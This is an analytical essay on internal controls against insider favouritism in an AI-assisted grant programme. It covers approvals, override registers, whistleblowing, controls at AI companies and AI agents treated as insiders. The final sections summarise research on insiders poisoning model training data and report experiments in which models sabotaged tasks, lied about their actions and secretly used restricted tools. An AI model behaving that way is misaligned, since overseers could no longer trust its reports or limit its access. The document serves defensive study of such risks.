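Both samples, like the lottery, court and other known cases, leave out schemes that nobody noticed and those that controls prevented. ACFE accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. All but one of CERT's insider cases ended with a finding of guilt in court, so its sample also excludes frauds that an employer dealt with privately.

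Narrow favouritism may also be harder to notice than most of these frauds. ACFE found corruption, such as bribery or a conflict of interest, in 45% of cases, but 90% involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, which can leave a gap in the accounts. If the grant programme has a fixed budget, it spends no more by approving the family's applications, so its accounts still balance. The applicants it would otherwise have funded lose out.

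### Dividing the work and approving changes

Separation of duties means that nobody controls every step of a decision. In the grant programme, the clerk who enters a company's turnover shouldn't be able to approve its application, and the engineer who trains a model shouldn't be able to put it into use. Officials whose past decisions serve as training labels shouldn't choose which of those decisions go into the training data. Separation stops a clerk acting alone from inflating a figure and then approving the application. It doesn't stop two people who cooperate, and Cummings and colleagues describe insiders who recruited coworkers to get round such limits. It also fails when both people answer to the manager who wants the favour.

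Under two-person approval, the system blocks any new model, prompt, threshold, exception or dataset until a second person has approved it. That person needs to see the effect of the change as well as its wording. Before approving extra points for "strategic regional suppliers", for example, they could check which of last year's decisions the rule would reverse, and might notice that nearly all the companies that would benefit share an owner.

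Developers who can choose their own approver can choose an accomplice. If the system instead picks at random from 30 qualified people, a single accomplice has a one in 30 chance of receiving the request. But a developer who keeps withdrawing and resubmitting the request, for a total of 20 draws, has about a 49% chance of reaching the accomplice at least once, so the log has to include withdrawn requests. The two approvals must also come from two different people. The credit card developer used a colleague's account, which a physical security key would have made much harder.

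Least privilege means giving each person only the access that their job requires. A caseworker may need to read a company's accounts but not edit them. Time-limited access also expires automatically, so a database administrator might get permission to edit stored results for only two hours, to fix one named fault. These two controls mainly protect input records, parameters and stored results. Cummings and colleagues often saw employees accumulate privileges over years without anyone reviewing them. A senior official can defeat both controls by requesting permanent access that nobody dares to refuse.

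An employee who can't see the exception list can't report a suspicious entry, so the programme could let many employees read the rules but few change them. Wider access makes it more likely that someone will leak scoring criteria to applicants, who could then game them. That risk is smaller for a list of named exceptions, since knowing the list doesn't help a company that isn't on it.

### Overrides, declared interests and compulsory leave

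A register of overrides, drawn from the log, should also name anyone who asked for the override. If officials overrule 1% of the programme's decisions, or 2,000 a year, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each could read them all in 500 hours. The reviewer shouldn't report to the officials in the register. This control can reveal that an official has repeatedly helped related companies, but it works poorly if the official invents good reasons or a superior makes requests only in conversation.

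Conflict-of-interest declarations can help an auditor decide whom to investigate, but they are more useful if the programme checks them before each decision. Software can then assign each file to someone with no declared connection to the company. It can run the same check when a developer proposes a rule that benefits particular companies. These checks miss undeclared friendships, and they can also miss two officials who approve each other's relatives, because neither has a declared interest in the file they handle. The reviewer should therefore look for pairs of officials who repeatedly help each other's connections.

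Compulsory leave and job rotation put someone else in an employee's place. If a clerk has to edit each of the family's twenty records by hand, and the applications arrive at random times during the year, two weeks of leave has about a 54% chance of covering at least one application. That application might fail, or the family might phone and ask for the absent clerk. The programme has to suspend the clerk's account during the leave, or the clerk can make the edit from home. Leave is much weaker against a line in an exception list, which keeps working while its author is away.

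In ACFE's data, organisations with job rotation or mandatory leave had a median fraud duration of 8 months and a median loss of $65,000, compared with 12 months and $128,000 at the others. This doesn't prove that the policies made the difference, because larger organisations were more likely to have them (32%, compared with 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees) and were also more likely to have each of the other controls in the survey.

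### Reporting channels that bypass the boss

Employees supplied 55% of the tips in ACFE's cases, and customers and vendors supplied about a third. A grant programme would probably depend even more on its own staff for tips, because rejected applicants can't see how it treated anyone else.

The median fraud lasted 12 months in organisations with a hotline and 17 months in those without one. A hotline helps only if the report reaches the right person. Among whistleblowers who told someone directly instead of using a formal channel, 32% went first to their immediate supervisor. If that supervisor arranged the favour, the whistleblower has alerted the culprit. Reports about the programme should therefore go to an outside body, such as the national audit office, and whistleblowers should have legal protection against retaliation.

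The evidence that fraud awareness training produces more tips is weaker than ACFE suggests. ACFE describes trained employees as more than twice as likely as untrained ones to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, based on the finding that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training. But 67% of the organisations in the study provided such training to employees, so the share would have been close to 71% even if training had made no difference.

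Anonymity does little to protect a source when only two people knew about a change. The audit office can protect the source by inspecting several programmes at once, so that the visit doesn't reveal that someone complained. Unannounced inspections may be worthwhile anyway. Frauds lasted a median of eight months at organisations that used surprise audits and 16 months at those that didn't, although this comparison has the same weakness as the one for compulsory leave.

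### Favouritism ordered from the top

A director who wants to help the family may be able to appoint both approvers, choose the reviewer of the override register and excuse favoured staff from compulsory leave. Examiners in ACFE's survey named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases. Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds, but their frauds lasted longest and they were punished least severely. Their organisations dismissed them in 52% of cases, compared with 75% for ordinary employees, and imposed no punishment in 12%, compared with 2% for ordinary employees.

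The director may not need a willing accomplice. Cummings and colleagues found that managers mostly involved subordinates who didn't know they were helping with a fraud. In the grant programme, a director could tell a clerk that a company had phoned to correct its turnover, and the log would then contain only the clerk's name. Staff therefore need the right to demand such instructions in writing, and the record should include the name of whoever gave them.

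A minister can often help particular companies lawfully by publishing a new criterion, which competitors and journalists can then challenge. The programme could encourage this by requiring publication of any rule that would have changed the result for fewer than, say, 50 of last year's applicants. A director could avoid the requirement by broadening the rule, but would then have to fund many companies they did not intend to favour.

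The national audit office could also hold one of the two approvals for the exception list. This works only as long as the same minister doesn't control the audit office.

### Controls at AI companies

The grant programme may also depend on insiders at the company that built its language model. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) analyse secret or unauthorised changes to leading AI models. They rate foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. After initial training on public text, a model usually learns from private data. An attacker generally needs inside access to poison these data, and companies may check them less carefully than public text.

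Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to authorise each model release and independently checking that the released model is the one they authorised. Logs should record who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it should behave. They also recommend similar approval for changes to training data and to the filters that remove poisoned samples. Companies can test those filters by planting samples known to be malicious.

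Banerjee and Aarne also recommend dividing work on the filters between teams, so that no ordinary insider understands the whole process. They acknowledge that this lowers productivity and concentrates power in the few people who do understand it. They are especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers pose a different risk because they work directly with the data and parameters, and their actions attract less attention.

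When Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at preventing theft. The controls include two-party authorisation for access to a model's parameters and tighter management of changes. Two-party authorisation may also hinder an insider who wants to alter the parameters directly, but someone who poisons training data or edits a prompt may not need that access. At xAI, one unauthorised prompt change bypassed code review, so a review requirement needs software to enforce it.

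Some of Anthropic's newer commitments concern its own leadership. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's security must now protect against insiders, and that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). A customer can't tell from a written policy how well it works, but could ask how often a second person has rejected a proposed change.

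### Slower fixes, watched staff and routine signatures

Banerjee and Aarne warn that many security measures reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. If a software fault makes the system start refusing eligible farms on a Friday evening, and the second approver is away until Monday, an emergency procedure could let one engineer fix it immediately. The change would expire after 24 hours unless someone else approved it. Insiders may label ordinary changes as emergencies, so the reviewer should count how often each person uses the procedure.

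Staff monitoring can also become oppressive. Cummings and colleagues mention a financial institution that bans printing, pencils and paper for some staff who handle customer data, while supervisors watch them from a raised floor. Employees who feel watched may hesitate to open a suspicious-looking file, which could reduce the number of tips.

Searching employees' private lives for warning signs would mostly produce false alarms. ACFE reports that 29% of perpetrators had financial difficulties, but it has no comparison group of honest employees. Suppose the programme employs 500 people, two of them dishonest, and 15% of the honest ones have money troubles. A list of everyone with money troubles would include about 75 honest people and would miss both dishonest ones about half the time. Criminal record checks wouldn't help much either, since 88% of perpetrators had never faced a fraud charge.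 Logging what people do to applications and rules is less intrusive and more relevant to favouritism.

Approvals can turn into routine signatures, particularly if the second person assumes that the first has checked everything. The programme can measure this by occasionally submitting a harmless test change with an obvious fault. If approvers catch 12 of 20 test changes, their detection rate is about 60%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Approvers will probably read more carefully if they have less to read. If only a tenth of the programme's 2,600 yearly changes can affect particular applicants, spending an hour on each of those would take 260 hours a year.

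### AI agents with a clerk's access

An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as editing records or sending messages, may now have the access that a clerk once had. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the US government's insider-risk programmes to such systems. The paper defines insider risk by two features, authorised access and harmful use of that access, whether deliberate or mistaken. AI models in government increasingly have both, but most existing rules define an insider as a person.

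In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, lied about their actions and secretly tried to use restricted tools. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in such tests may not carry over to ordinary use. They recommend testing each model under adversarial conditions that resemble its actual job, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the model evaded both. Agencies should also decide in advance which behaviour will lead them to revoke a model's access.

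Some controls on people transfer easily to agents. The programme can restrict an agent's permissions and record everything it does without intruding on anyone's private life. The nearest equivalent to compulsory leave is to give the agent's work to another company's model for two weeks and compare the results. Two-person approval needs more care. Two copies of one model may share the same flaw or loyalty, so the second approver should be a person or an independently built model.

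For narrow favouritism, a person acting through an agent may be a more immediate danger than an agent with its own aims. A clerk who can't edit turnover figures might ask an agent with edit access to change them. The agent should therefore have no more access than the person instructing it, and the log should name that person. The agent's prompt should also state who can authorise exceptions. In CV-screening tests by Roy and colleagues, this nearly eliminated unauthorised overrides.

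Replacing clerks with AI agents also removes potential witnesses. Tips from employees exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds in ACFE's survey, more than internal audits did. Pistillo and colleagues count whistleblowing by a model as an insider risk, because the model could leak classified or sensitive information. A grant programme could limit this risk by letting its agents report suspicious instructions only to the audit office. Audit staff would have to check the reports, and the programme would need to measure how many were false before relying on them.
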